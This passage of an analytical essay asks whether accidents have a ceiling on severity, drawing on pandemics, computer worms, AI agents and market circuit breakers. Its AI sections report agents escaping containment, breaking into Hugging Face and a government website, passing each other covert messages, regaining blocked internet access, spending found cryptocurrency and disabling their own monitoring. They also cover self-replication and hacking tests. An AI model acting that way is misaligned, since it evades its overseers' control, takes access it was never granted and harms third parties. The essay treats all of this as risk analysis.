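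The World Health Organization ruled out a laboratory accident at the time, after Soviet and Chinese laboratories said they had never kept the virus or had not worked with it for years. Their assurance is weak evidence, given what Soviet officials said about Sverdlovsk two years later. *The Modes of Evolutionary Emergence of Primal and Late Pandemic Influenza Virus* still treats the origin as unknown. It argues that the virus's mixture of genes could have formed naturally, and that a laboratory responsible for the leak would have admitted it by now. The first argument does not account for the missing 27 years, and the second is optimistic about a laboratory's willingness to admit a leak.

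In *The 1977 H1N1 Influenza Virus Reemergence Demonstrated Gain-of-Function Hazards*, Furmanski replied to Rozo and Gronvall that a virus from a vaccine trial is still a laboratory virus that someone released by mistake, and that which laboratory it came from matters little. He is right as far as judging how widely an escape can spread.

The virus was mild. Rozo and Gronvall cite a death rate of about 5 per 100,000 people, slightly below that of seasonal influenza. Even at that rate, 10,000 people would die in a country of 200 million, more than the official toll at Bhopal. But it is unclear how many deaths the escaped strain caused, because another influenza virus, H3N2, was circulating at the same time. British laboratories did not confirm a death from the returned H1N1 until its fourth winter.

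### When the quantity released still matters

The epidemic may have begun with thousands of infected recruits, if Chu's account is correct, or with one person, if a laboratory worker carried the virus home. The final-size equation gives almost the same total number of infections in both cases, provided that the virus spreads beyond the first few cases.

An outbreak that starts with a single case may die out early. The infected person might stay at home, or might infect one other person who infects nobody. At *R* = 2, the outbreak has a 20% chance of dying out early if everyone is infectious for the same length of time, and a 50% chance if the infectious period varies widely between people (following an exponential distribution). With ten separate cases, the chance that all ten outbreaks die out is at most one in a thousand.

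The quantity released also affects whether there is a first case. Suppose each escaping virus particle has a one-in-a-million chance of infecting somebody. A thousand particles would then cause an infection about 0.1% of the time, while ten million would almost certainly cause at least one. Releasing more than ten million would barely raise the chance of a first case.

When *R* is above 1, then, a smaller stock mostly makes an epidemic less likely, without making it much less severe. Reducing the stock therefore loses much of its benefit, though eliminating it still works.

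When *R* is below 1, the expected size of an outbreak is still proportional to the number of initial cases. Each initial case leads on average to 1/(1 − *R*) cases, including itself, so 100 initial cases would lead to about 200 cases at *R* = 0.5 and about 1,000 at *R* = 0.9.

A 1955 polio vaccine accident in the United States seems to have followed this pattern. Dhawan and colleagues report that doctors gave about 120,000 doses of Cutter Laboratories vaccine that contained live virus. The accident left 164 people with severe paralysis and killed ten. Vaccinated children infected family members, but the virus spread little in the wider community, so half as many contaminated doses would probably have done about half as much harm.

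Most known escapes have stayed small. Dhawan and colleagues count 70 reported laboratory leaks between 1901 and 2024, of which 56 led to cases in the community and 29 to deaths. An analyst who had studied only escapes like Sverdlovsk, where nobody infected anyone else, could not have predicted how far the 1977 influenza would spread. This supports premise 4 for hazards that replicate.

### Limits set by hosts

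An epidemic has a ceiling too. The number of deaths is:

deaths = *N* × *z* × *f*

Here *f* is the fatality rate, the share of infected people who die. It can be very low even when *z* is high, as in 1977, because a disease's severity in each patient does not enter the final-size equation directly. But *f* has to be measured, so nobody knows it beforehand for a new pathogen.

Immunity can greatly reduce *z*. If *R* is 2 and 45% of people are fully immune at the start, each case infects only 1.1 others on average, and about 10% of the population catches the disease instead of 80%. But immunity is often partial. Chakraverty and colleagues found signs that many older adults had caught H1N1 again.

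Behaviour matters for the same reason. If people cut their contacts by a quarter, *R* falls from 2 to 1.5 and the share infected falls from 80% to 58%. If they halve their contacts, a large outbreak cannot happen while the change lasts. An epidemic also allows more time to act than most toxic clouds. The 1977 influenza took months to leave China, but some outbreaks are much faster. At the US Air Force Academy, 76% of the cadets fell ill within nine days. Quarantines and closures are engineered caps, because they work only while people keep to them.

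Some outbreaks stop on their own. The swine influenza at Fort Dix infected about 230 soldiers and killed one, but never spread beyond the training group. Chance may have ended it, or *R* may have been above 1 in the crowded barracks and below 1 outside.

The number of people within reach also limits the severity of an accident at most chemical plants, but that number depends partly on how much of the chemical is stored. A pathogen spreads through contact between hosts, and each infected host produces more of it. The harm it can do is therefore limited by the hosts it can reach rather than by the initial stock. For computer worms or copied AI models, the hosts would be machines.

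When the number of susceptible people limits the severity of an accident, that limit can rise even if the stored pathogen stays in a freezer. *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* gives the example of H2N2, the influenza subtype that replaced H1N1 in 1957 and disappeared in 1968. In 2005, laboratories in 18 countries received H2N2 samples by mistake in routine test kits, and health authorities told them to destroy the samples. Nobody born since 1968 could have become immune through ordinary infection. That group included everyone up to about age 37 in 2005 and everyone up to about age 58 by 2026.

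## Whether AI systems lack a ceiling on severity

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine. The Slammer worm of January 2003 was only 376 bytes long, about the length of a short paragraph. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm* (2003) found that the number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds. The worm spread worldwide in about ten minutes and infected at least 75,000 machines.

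At that rate, one infected machine becomes 75,000 after about 16 doublings, or less than two and a half minutes. Growth slowed after about three minutes because parts of the network had no bandwidth left for more copies. Code Red, a worm from 2001, took 37 minutes to double but infected more than 359,000 machines, so a faster worm does not necessarily infect more machines. Moore, Paxson and colleagues explain in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that a worm choosing addresses at random eventually finds every susceptible machine. The number of those machines therefore limits its spread, as the number of susceptible people limits an epidemic. Slammer did nothing except copy itself, but the traffic overloaded networks and disabled database servers.

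Ordinary updates can reach even more machines. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand.

Neither accident involved AI. If premise 3 is true simply because software is small and easy to copy, it was already true in 2003. The argument that AI is different depends on how AI systems scale, replicate and act through networks.

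### Scale

An operator can enlarge an AI system by giving it more computing power or by running more copies of it. The copies are identical, so they all share any fault. In *AI Accidents*, a policy brief from Georgetown University, Arnold and Toner (2021) imagine a company that updates its driverless taxis to brake when they detect a human face. The taxis then brake for Bruce Springsteen's face on tour posters carried by city buses, causing thousands of collisions across the country.

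Suppose a fleet has 1,000 machines, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing in a given year. If they fail independently, about one fails each year, and the chance of ten failing in the same year is roughly one in ten million. If every failure comes from a shared fault, most years have no failures, but about once in a thousand years all the machines fail together. Both cases average one failure a year, but the worst year is far worse with the shared fault.

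The severity of an AI accident is limited to the number of copies running multiplied by the harm each could do. But an operator can rent more servers within minutes, so a count of the copies made in the morning could be far too low by the afternoon. The Buncefield depot had a similar problem when petrol kept arriving by pipeline after the tank was full.

### Replication

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) tested whether AI models can copy themselves to new machines. Each AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) received a single instruction to break into a test server and set up a working copy of a model there, with no further human help. Agents built on downloadable models copied themselves, while Claude and GPT agents copied a different, downloadable model. The tests harmed nobody, and they did not show whether agents would do this without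 being told to.

One objection is that copies need scarce hardware. The largest models run on expensive chips in data centres, and the data centres' owners can switch them off. If copies could run only there, the number of chips would set a rough ceiling on severity.

Zhou and Freeman (2026) challenge this objection in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a study from the AI company Anthropic. They think small models may be only months from being able to spread across cheap household devices, where there would be no central point to shut off. A model with 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) set up a running AI model on 8 of 9 types of hardware. Slammer could infect only machines with one particular flaw, but a model that can work out how to use an unfamiliar device might have many more potential hosts, and nobody could count them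 by looking for a single flaw.

Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the individual steps of self-replication but made mistakes when combining them. A stronger model, GLM-5.2, completed the whole process in simplified tests, and Zhou and Freeman expected small models to match it by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that the tests left out some security steps. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 reached all eight simulated devices in four of five trials, that the study presents these results as an upper bound, and that a full rogue replicator does not yet exist.

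Cheap hardware is also very slow. Saxton reports that Anthropic linked 15 television boxes, costing about $55 each, and ran a model with 26 billion parameters on them at 0.39 tokens (pieces of words) per second, or about 25,000 words a day. In tests of hacking ability in April, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, allowed some models up to 100 million tokens per attempt. The television boxes would need about eight years to produce that many. This somewhat overstates the time an attempt would take, because some of those tokens are text the model reads, which is faster than writing.

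Smaller models run faster but are less dependable. Saxton put a model with a billion parameters on a home computer that controls lights and gave it a list of three devices it was allowed to use. The model tried to switch on a garage light that did not exist. Even that model was a 768-megabyte file, about two million times the size of the Slammer worm. Size therefore affects how fast copies of an AI can move and which machines can run them, but it doesn't limit how many copies there can eventually be.

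Zhou and Freeman expect such a replicator to take days to double. At three days per doubling, it would reach 75,000 copies in about seven weeks. Its growth would stop if owners or internet companies removed each copy within about four days on average, because each copy would then produce fewer than one more before it was removed. Slammer spread too fast for people to stop it this way. But few households check their television box for unauthorized software.

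The hardware objection is therefore strong for today's most capable models and weak for small ones. Scarce chips limit how many highly capable copies can run, but this limit matters less as smaller models improve. The number of infected devices shows how widely a model has spread but doesn't measure severity, since copies running on a million slow television boxes would kill nobody unless they could do something harmful.

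### Breaking into networks

The best recent evidence on what an AI system could reach through a network comes from AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December. Zero Energy is a simulated company network. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that it took five months to build and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The institute's earlier test networks each had a weak route that the builders had planted, but this one had none. The institute tested three OpenAI models on it:

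| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, so its true success rate under these conditions is probably above 78%. At the median cost per run, a million dollars would pay for about 6,000 such runs, so money does little to limit how many networks one operator could attack.

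The conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse this kind of work. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The test did no harm because the whole network was simulated. It does not show that members of the public could use the model to break into a real company.

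Safeguards are an engineered cap on severity, but people who download a model may be able to remove them. In 2025 the AI Security Institute found that downloadable models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models at hacking. The gap was smaller in a later comparison, though the institute warns that downloadable models may take longer to match the most recent jumps in capability.

Other tests suggest that current models still have limits. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. According to its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category.

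A test on simulated industrial controls is more directly relevant to deaths. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the AI Security Institute's simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 tries. No earlier model had completed it. Real plants also have relief valves, manual controls and staff, so an attacker who reaches a control system does not necessarily cause a release.

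### What AI agents have done outside simulations

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of the isolated computers meant to contain them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained some private data and took login details for its messaging system. Some private test data ended up in a public collection. OpenAI says its customers' data and products were unaffected, and OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an AI-generated summary, says the agents stole no customer data.

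OpenAI had meant most of the agents to work separately, but the agents found a way to leave messages for one another and pooled the computing power of separate test runs. A worst-case estimate based on a single agent would have left this out, just as an estimate based on one cylinder at the St. Louis gas depot would have left out the other 8,000.

A month earlier, OpenAI's researchers had asked an agent to look into public spending on medicines in Australia. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the agent broke into a government statistics website and opened non-public files. The website held non-sensitive information about healthcare, and by late September the government had found no evidence that the agent had accessed personal information or reached further into the network. OpenAI learned of the breach in August and told the government on 10 September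 by emailing a general mailbox.

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had disclosed 19 incidents by mid-October. In one, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. In another, an agent used cryptocurrency from a wallet it had found online to pay for something it needed.

The harm in these cases was unauthorised access, stolen data, misspent money and repair work. None of them is known to have killed or injured anyone. Even if none of the 19 incidents did, that is weak evidence about rare incidents. If one incident in seven were deadly, a run of 19 without a death would still happen about 5% of the time.

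The public list may also be incomplete. Forlini (2026) points out in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* that OpenAI discloses incidents voluntarily. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research, cited by the American think tank CNAS (2026), argues that companies can more easily hide incidents that stay inside their own systems. Any missing incidents probably affect the count more than the worst case, because a company would struggle to hide an incident that killed people.

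### Whether AI inherits physical ceilings

An AI system can kill only through stocks of hazardous material, machines or people, and these have their own ceilings on severity. Arnold and Toner describe a chemical plant where an AI control system misreads damaged sensors and leaves the exhaust vents open during chlorine production, so the gas drifts towards the city centre. The ceiling on this accident's severity would be no higher than if a human operator had made the same mistake.

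A related objection is that more munitions or toxic gas generally means more casualties, but nobody can point to a similar relationship between casualties and the size or number of programs. Slammer infected tens of thousands of machines and CrowdStrike's update crashed millions, but neither was a mass-casualty event. On this view, anyone who wants to treat AI differently from other software should have to show why.

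The record supports this objection so far, though failed alarm software contributed to at least one accident linked to extra deaths, the 2003 blackout in North America. Software's capabilities also depend on what people connect to it, so a safe record with few connections does not guarantee safety as people add more.

One reply is that an AI system could affect many sites at once, so the ceiling on the harm it could cause would be the sum of the ceilings for those sites. On Marshall's assumption of 1,000 major chlorine installations with 4,000 people near each, the ceiling is 4,000 deaths for one installation and 4 million for all of them.

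The likely toll would be much lower. If every installation released 50 tonnes and killed people at the average rate for industrial chlorine, about 17,000 people would die, more than four times the official toll at Bhopal. But such an accident would require a way to reach every plant, despite their different owners, equipment and controls. If they all ran the same AI controller, one bad update might cause releases at all of them. Otherwise an AI system would have to break into each plant, which current models might manage at some plants but surely not at all.

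An inherited ceiling can also be very high. In one of Arnold and Toner's scenarios, an American missile-defence system mistakes glare on the horizon for an attack and launches interceptors. Chinese commanders think they are under attack and order a retaliatory strike. All the harm passes through existing weapons and human decisions, so the ceiling the AI system inherits is that of a nuclear war. A pathogen that spreads easily between people would also have a ceiling close to the world's population, whoever or whatever released it. The objection is right that AI inherits limits from the physical world, but this is reassuring only if everything the system can affect has a low ceiling.

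### Whether pursuing a goal raises the toll

Industrial accidents usually do far less harm than their ceilings allow, because nothing directs them. An AI system that pursues a goal might do much more of the harm it is capable of.

In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI blocked one of the agents' routes and rebuilt the system they had used to exchange messages. By 8 July the agents had found another way to exchange messages and regained access to the internet. Leaking gas does not look for another way out after someone closes a valve. Safety engineers often estimate the chance that several barriers will all fail by multiplying the chances that each will fail, but that calculation is wrong if a system that gets past one barrier then tries to get past the next.

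But the agents were trying to succeed at their task, not to cause harm. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* describes them as pursuing that success in ways nobody intended. Many already had the correct answer to the test question but wrongly believed they needed to do more, and the break-in did not improve their scores. A goal-directed system gets better at whatever it is pursuing, which makes deaths more likely only if they would help it succeed or if they are a side effect it ignores.

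The gas attack at Ypres roughly indicates how much intent can increase severity. On Jones's estimates, it killed about 15 to 27 times as many people per tonne as the average industrial chlorine release, although this was partly because the soldiers were so close. Nearly all the gas still missed them, and at Loos an attack with the same intent failed because the wind was unfavourable. Intent can therefore greatly increase the death toll and still leave it far below the ceiling, at least when the weapon depends on the weather. An AI system that could choose among many ways of causing harm would depend less on any one of them.

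### Which meaning of "no ceiling" applies

The number of people now alive limits how many of them an AI system could kill, however capable it is. The claim that an accident could always kill more people, whatever number someone names, is therefore false for people now alive.

As far as the public evidence shows, the claim that the limit is the whole human population does not hold for today's systems. To reach that limit, a system would need a way to kill nearly everyone, and it would have to keep going while people tried to stop it. Current models have compromised a simulated company network, but small models cannot yet reliably copy themselves from device to device. OpenAI stopped the agents' test runs once it understood what was happening. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, classify losses of control over AI by severity and by how hard it is to stop the harm.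 On their scale, the OpenAI incidents would probably count as "deviations", the mildest category, while human extinction is the most severe.

More capable systems could meet both conditions, and progress has been fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's attack on a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Seven months later, GPT-6.2 Astra completed a much harder attack in every attempt. These results don't show that AI systems are close to being able to kill everyone, which is very different from breaking into a company. But a forecaster could not safely assume that current limits will last for years.

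For many AI systems today, nobody can calculate the limit on severity in advance. The head of the AI Security Institute wrote of Zero Energy, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." An inspector examining OpenAI's medicine-spending agent in May would have had no reason to list an Australian government website among the things the agent might break into.

This does not apply to every AI system. Stix and colleagues argue that people can already reduce the danger by controlling where a system operates, which tools it has and what it is allowed to do. If a model controls one valve at one plant and has no network connection, its ceiling is the plant's ceiling. For an agent with internet access, those controls are engineered caps, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident got past several of them. Premise 3 is therefore true today in a limited sense. An AI agent on an open network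 has a ceiling, possibly a low one, but nobody can calculate it by inspecting the agent.

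## Limits on loss built into software and markets

The owner of an AI agent may be unable to calculate the most harm it could do, but can still try to set a maximum. Stock markets have been trying something similar since 1988. Most trading now runs through software, and a faulty program can lose millions of dollars in a minute, with no physical inventory to limit the loss. Although the harm is financial rather than loss of life, markets show how well people can impose a limit where no natural one exists.

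### Breakers, bands and exposure limits

A market-wide circuit breaker halts trading when prices fall too far. American exchanges adopted the first ones after 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones share index lost 22.6% in a day. The current rules compare the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, with its close on the previous day:

- A fall of 7% halts all share trading for 15 minutes.
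- A fall of 13% halts it for another 15 minutes.
- A fall of 20% closes the market for the rest of the day.

The first two halts apply only before 3:25 p.m., and each can happen only once a day.

The breaker limits how long people can keep trading in a falling market without a pause, but none of these percentages is a maximum loss. Prices can keep falling after a halt at 7%, and after a closure at 20% the market can fall another 20% the next morning. Five such days in a row would cut the index by 67%.

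A market-wide circuit breaker can also miss crashes in individual shares. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by the American exchanges and the brokers' regulator FINRA, describes the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. The Dow fell about 9% in 13 minutes and recovered within minutes. Trading continued because the breaker was then set to trigger at a 10% fall, and some shares sold for a penny.

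Exchanges have since added price bands for individual shares. For a large company, the band is normally 5% either side of the average price over the previous five minutes. Nobody may trade outside it, and if the price stays at the edge for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. The band moves down as the average falls, so it limits how quickly the price can fall without capping the total loss.

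Neither rule stops a firm from ruining itself. In November 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, which requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls that block any order that would take the firm or a customer over a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also block likely mistakes, such as duplicate orders. Each broker sets its own limits. This rule comes closest to an inventory limit because it caps total exposure rather than speed.

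### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10% of trading in American shares, had been subject to the rule for about a year when its software went wrong. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives the sequence:

1. Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In 2003 Knight stopped using one of the router's functions, called Power Peg, but left the code on its servers.
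2. Power Peg needed a counter to stop it once it had filled an order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not check that Power Peg still worked.
3. In July 2012 a technician installed new code on the router's servers but missed one of the eight. The new code reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg.
4. On 1 August, 212 small customer orders reached the eighth server and switched on Power Peg. With no counter to stop it, the server kept sending orders.

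While trying to fix the problem, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Those servers then began to run Power Peg as well.

Knight made four million trades in 45 minutes. It ended up owning about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold short another $3.15 billion. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, or about $10 million per minute of the fault.

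Knight's unwanted positions piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but nobody had connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. Knight was adding an average of $148 million a minute, so it would have passed $2 million in less than a second. The table estimates how much a working limit would have saved, assuming that the positions grew steadily and that Knight lost the same 6.9% of whatever it held.

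| Limit on total position | Time to reach it | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | under 1 second | $140,000 |
| $100 million | 41 seconds | $7 million |
| $1 billion | 7 minutes | $69 million |
| None | – | $460 million |

The real losses under a low limit might have been smaller still, because Knight's own orders moved prices. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10%. But a $2 million limit on the whole firm would also have stopped its ordinary business. That limit suited this account because it only temporarily held trades that the system could not match to an order. A limit for the whole firm would have had to be much higher, and would have allowed a much larger loss.

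Knight relied on people to notice a breach. Its monitoring screen had no alarms and did not show the limits, so whoever was watching had to know them already. Before the market opened, the system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these as alerts and nobody acted on them. Knight's compliance review had concluded that the firm satisfied Rule 15c3-5. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first case under the rule, according to the SEC (2013).

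### Four halts in March 2020

The market-wide breakers, unlike Knight's limit, have operated as designed. They halted American trading four times in ten days as COVID-19 spread.

| Date | Time of the 7% halt | Lowest point that day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 | −9.8% | −5.2% |

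All of the more than 9,000 listed securities stopped trading on time. Futures, which are contracts to buy or sell at a later date, stopped about a minute after each trigger. CME, the Chicago exchange where they trade, did not receive the automatic signal, so its staff halted trading by hand when they heard the announcement on a conference call. Traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts during these delays.

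It is harder to say whether the halts helped. The MWCB Working Group concluded that they calmed the market, because prices swung less from second to second afterwards. But three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, when trading is usually most erratic, so the market might have settled down without them. The group was also made up of the exchanges that run the circuit breakers, and its advisers were firms that trade on those exchanges.

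*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reports more mixed results. It used records of individual trades and found that shares were more volatile immediately after the market reopened, but that investors bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest. Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, saw no obvious signs that the market had stopped working properly before the halts. In Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, he suggests that the market would probably have been fine without them.

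### China's breaker lasted four trading days

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 1 January 2016. A 5% move in the CSI 300 share index halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, by Jian, Zhu and colleagues, reports that the breaker closed the market on both 4 and 7 January. On 4 January the index reached the first trigger at 1:12 p.m. and the second at 1:33, less than seven minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January it reached them at 9:42 and 9:58 a.m., so investors could trade for only about 13 minutes all day.

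According to BOFIT (2016), a research institute at the Bank of Finland, the regulator suspended the breaker that evening and said it had amplified volatility. At those thresholds, the breaker would have halted trading 20 times the previous summer.

The short distance between the triggers probably mattered too. After the first halt, investors knew that a further fall of two percentage points would stop them from selling until the next day. Something similar had happened in the United States on 27 October 1997, when exchanges first used their circuit breaker. It halted trading after a fall of 4.5%, and a second trigger closed the market for the day 24 minutes after trading resumed. The exchanges later raised the first threshold to 10%.

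The American thresholds had become that tight partly unintentionally, because they were set in points and the Dow had risen. In 1988 the first trigger was a 250-point fall, then 12% of the Dow. By early 1997 a fall of that size was less than 4%. The exchanges had raised the trigger to 350 points, but that was still too low.

### The magnet effect

An investor who plans to sell shares gradually over an afternoon is safer selling them all immediately if a trading halt looks likely, because there may be no later chance. When many investors do this, their sales push the price towards the level that triggers a halt. Where this "magnet effect" is strong, a circuit breaker helps to cause halts that were meant only for emergencies. Studies of the effect disagree, and Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, call breakers "ill-understood and understudied".

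*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) compares a mathematical model of a market with and without a breaker, then tests the model on trades in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020, measuring how far the market was from the nearest trigger. As the market got closer to a trigger, prices became more volatile, large falls became more likely and trading became heavier. This method can use ordinary days as well as the few days with a halt. But falling markets tend to become more volatile even without a breaker, so it is hard to separate the breaker's effect from that of the fall itself.

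Jian and colleagues tried to separate them by comparing second-by-second data on Chinese index futures for the four days with a breaker against a period without one, when the index moved far enough that it would have triggered a halt. Sudden price jumps became more likely near the trigger only when there was a breaker. The probability of a further fall and ordinary volatility did not change. More people wanted to trade immediately, but the supply of offers to trade with them did not grow to match.

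That is fairly good evidence of a magnet effect, though it depends on two unusual days. *Do Circuit Breakers Impede Trading Behavior?* studied the same Chinese breaker but found no magnet effect between its two thresholds.

Studies of limits on single shares are just as divided. *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) describes research on 345 Taiwanese shares, which found that prices sped up towards the upper daily limit but showed only weak signs of doing so near the lower one. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) found that prices slowed near both limits. *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* examined 3,271 pauses on two European markets and found that trading slowed as a pause approached.

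Investors who cannot sell one share can usually sell another, so a pause in a single share gives them less reason to rush to sell beforehand than a halt of the whole market does. That might explain some of the disagreement. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, studied nine whole-market halts in six countries in March 2020. They found that price movements accelerated before the halts and that in most cases the market was more stable afterwards.

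The MWCB Working Group found no magnet effect in the American halts, partly because the index kept falling after trading resumed but stopped before reaching the 13% threshold. This is a weak test, since the effect concerns trading before a halt, and on 16 March the market traded for only one second before halting. The magnet effect is most likely real for tight breakers that close a whole market, and small or absent for brief pauses. Chen recommends wider thresholds in markets where prices normally move more.

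South Korea's exchange first restricts automated trading briefly, a measure called a sidecar, and then uses a full circuit breaker to halt all trading if the main index falls 8%. *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* (Lee, 2026) reports that the exchange had used the sidecar on that index 43 times in 2026 by 30 July, compared with 26 times in the 2008 financial crisis. Shares often kept falling until the full breaker halted trading. Heavy selling would trigger both measures, so this doesn't prove that the sidecars made things worse.

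The Korean exchange halted trading on 28 July (Xinhua, *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs*, 2026) and again the next day (The Korea Times, *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall*, 2026). Each time, the KOSPI had fallen more than 8% from the previous day's close.

### Limits for software and AI agents

Software engineers also limit losses, and each of their methods bounds a different quantity.

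| Limit | How it works | Quantity it bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Staged rollout | An update goes to a few machines first | Machines running a faulty version before someone notices |
| Isolated cells | Separate copies of a service each handle some of the customers | Customers that one failure can reach |
| Rate limit | The service refuses requests above a set number per minute | Actions per minute |
| Spending cap | The service stops when a budget runs out | Money spent through one account |
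| Narrow permissions | An agent can use only listed files, tools and websites | Systems the agent can read or change |

If CrowdStrike had sent its faulty update to 1% of the affected computers first, and had noticed the crashes before going further, about 85,000 computers would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. But each stage has to run under real conditions. Knight also installed its new code in stages, over several days. The exchange programme the code was written for did not start until 1 August, so nobody could see from the earlier stages what the old code would do with the programme's orders.

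Dividing a service into cells limits how many customers one failure can affect, much as storing ammonium nitrate in separate piles limits how much can explode at once. If a service divides a million customers equally among 20 cells, the failure of one cell affects 50,000 customers. That protection disappears if the operator sends the same bad update to every cell at once.

A rate limit bounds the total number of actions only if somebody intervenes. An agent that can send ten emails a minute can send 14,400 in a day.

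None of these quantities measures harm directly. A $200 spending cap would still cover the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra to take over the simulated company network, which was $168. An agent with permission to change only one file could do a lot of damage if that file is a company's payroll.

### How a cap differs from an inventory

Physical ceilings are usually far above the toll of any likely accident, but an engineered cap can be set much closer to the loss its owner is prepared to accept. If Knight's $2 million limit had worked, it would almost immediately have stopped the position from growing.

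But a cap may not be enforced. Knight's limit, for example, was only a number in a system that never used it. A company can also raise a cap that restricts its business, and doing so takes seconds, whereas building a larger tank takes months and is easy to see. Such changes are not always mistakes, and China was probably right to drop its circuit breaker, but a limit that people can remove after four days is much less fixed than a tank wall.

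People can also get around a cap by splitting their activity. If each account can spend $1,000, someone with ten accounts can spend $10,000. Rule 15c3-5 requires each broker to add up a customer's exposure, but a customer who uses ten brokers may still have ten separate limits. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents pooled the computing power of separate test runs, which would get around a cap on each run's computing power.

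A software cap may also depend on the system it is supposed to limit. Knight's monitoring tool fell behind during heavy trading, so its reports were least accurate when the firm most needed them. An AI agent may be able to change the cap itself. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that its agents had weakened the company's monitoring during routine tasks (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

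### Hardware limits and outside parties

These weaknesses are much smaller if the cap is outside the system's reach. An exchange can reject a broker's orders even if all the broker's own controls have failed. If an agent has a prepaid card with $500 on it, the bank can decline any payment that exceeds the balance, and the agent cannot change the balance by rewriting its own code. The agent might still find money elsewhere, as one of OpenAI's agents did when it used a cryptocurrency wallet it had found online.

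Hardware can impose even firmer limits. A computer with no network connection cannot send anything over a network. A one-way optical link has a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so data can enter a system through it but not leave. A power supply's capacity limits how many chips it can run. Someone has to handle the equipment to change these limits, though an agent might persuade a person to do it.

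Premise 3 fails for an AI system if limits like these cover every way it could do serious harm. The system then has a ceiling on harm that an inspector can check, even though engineers supplied that ceiling.

However, outside parties must be fast and well informed to limit losses. CME took about a minute to halt its futures in March 2020, and a delay that long would have cost Knight $10 million at its average rate of loss. Knight also sent its orders to several trading venues, so no single exchange could have seen its whole position.

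The firmest limits also make an agent less useful. A company that wants an agent to order supplies or answer customers' emails has to connect it to suppliers or customers. A hardware limit can block its other connections, but the company still needs permissions, rate limits and spending caps for what the agent can reach through this one.

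## Candidate measures of an AI system's hazard inventory

Spending caps and staged rollouts each limit something an operator can count, but none of these counts measures how dangerous an AI system is overall. Chemical regulators use tonnage for that purpose. It is useful because it passes four tests:

1. An inspector can measure it before an accident.
2. It adds up across sites. Two sites with 10 tonnes of chlorine each hold 20 tonnes.
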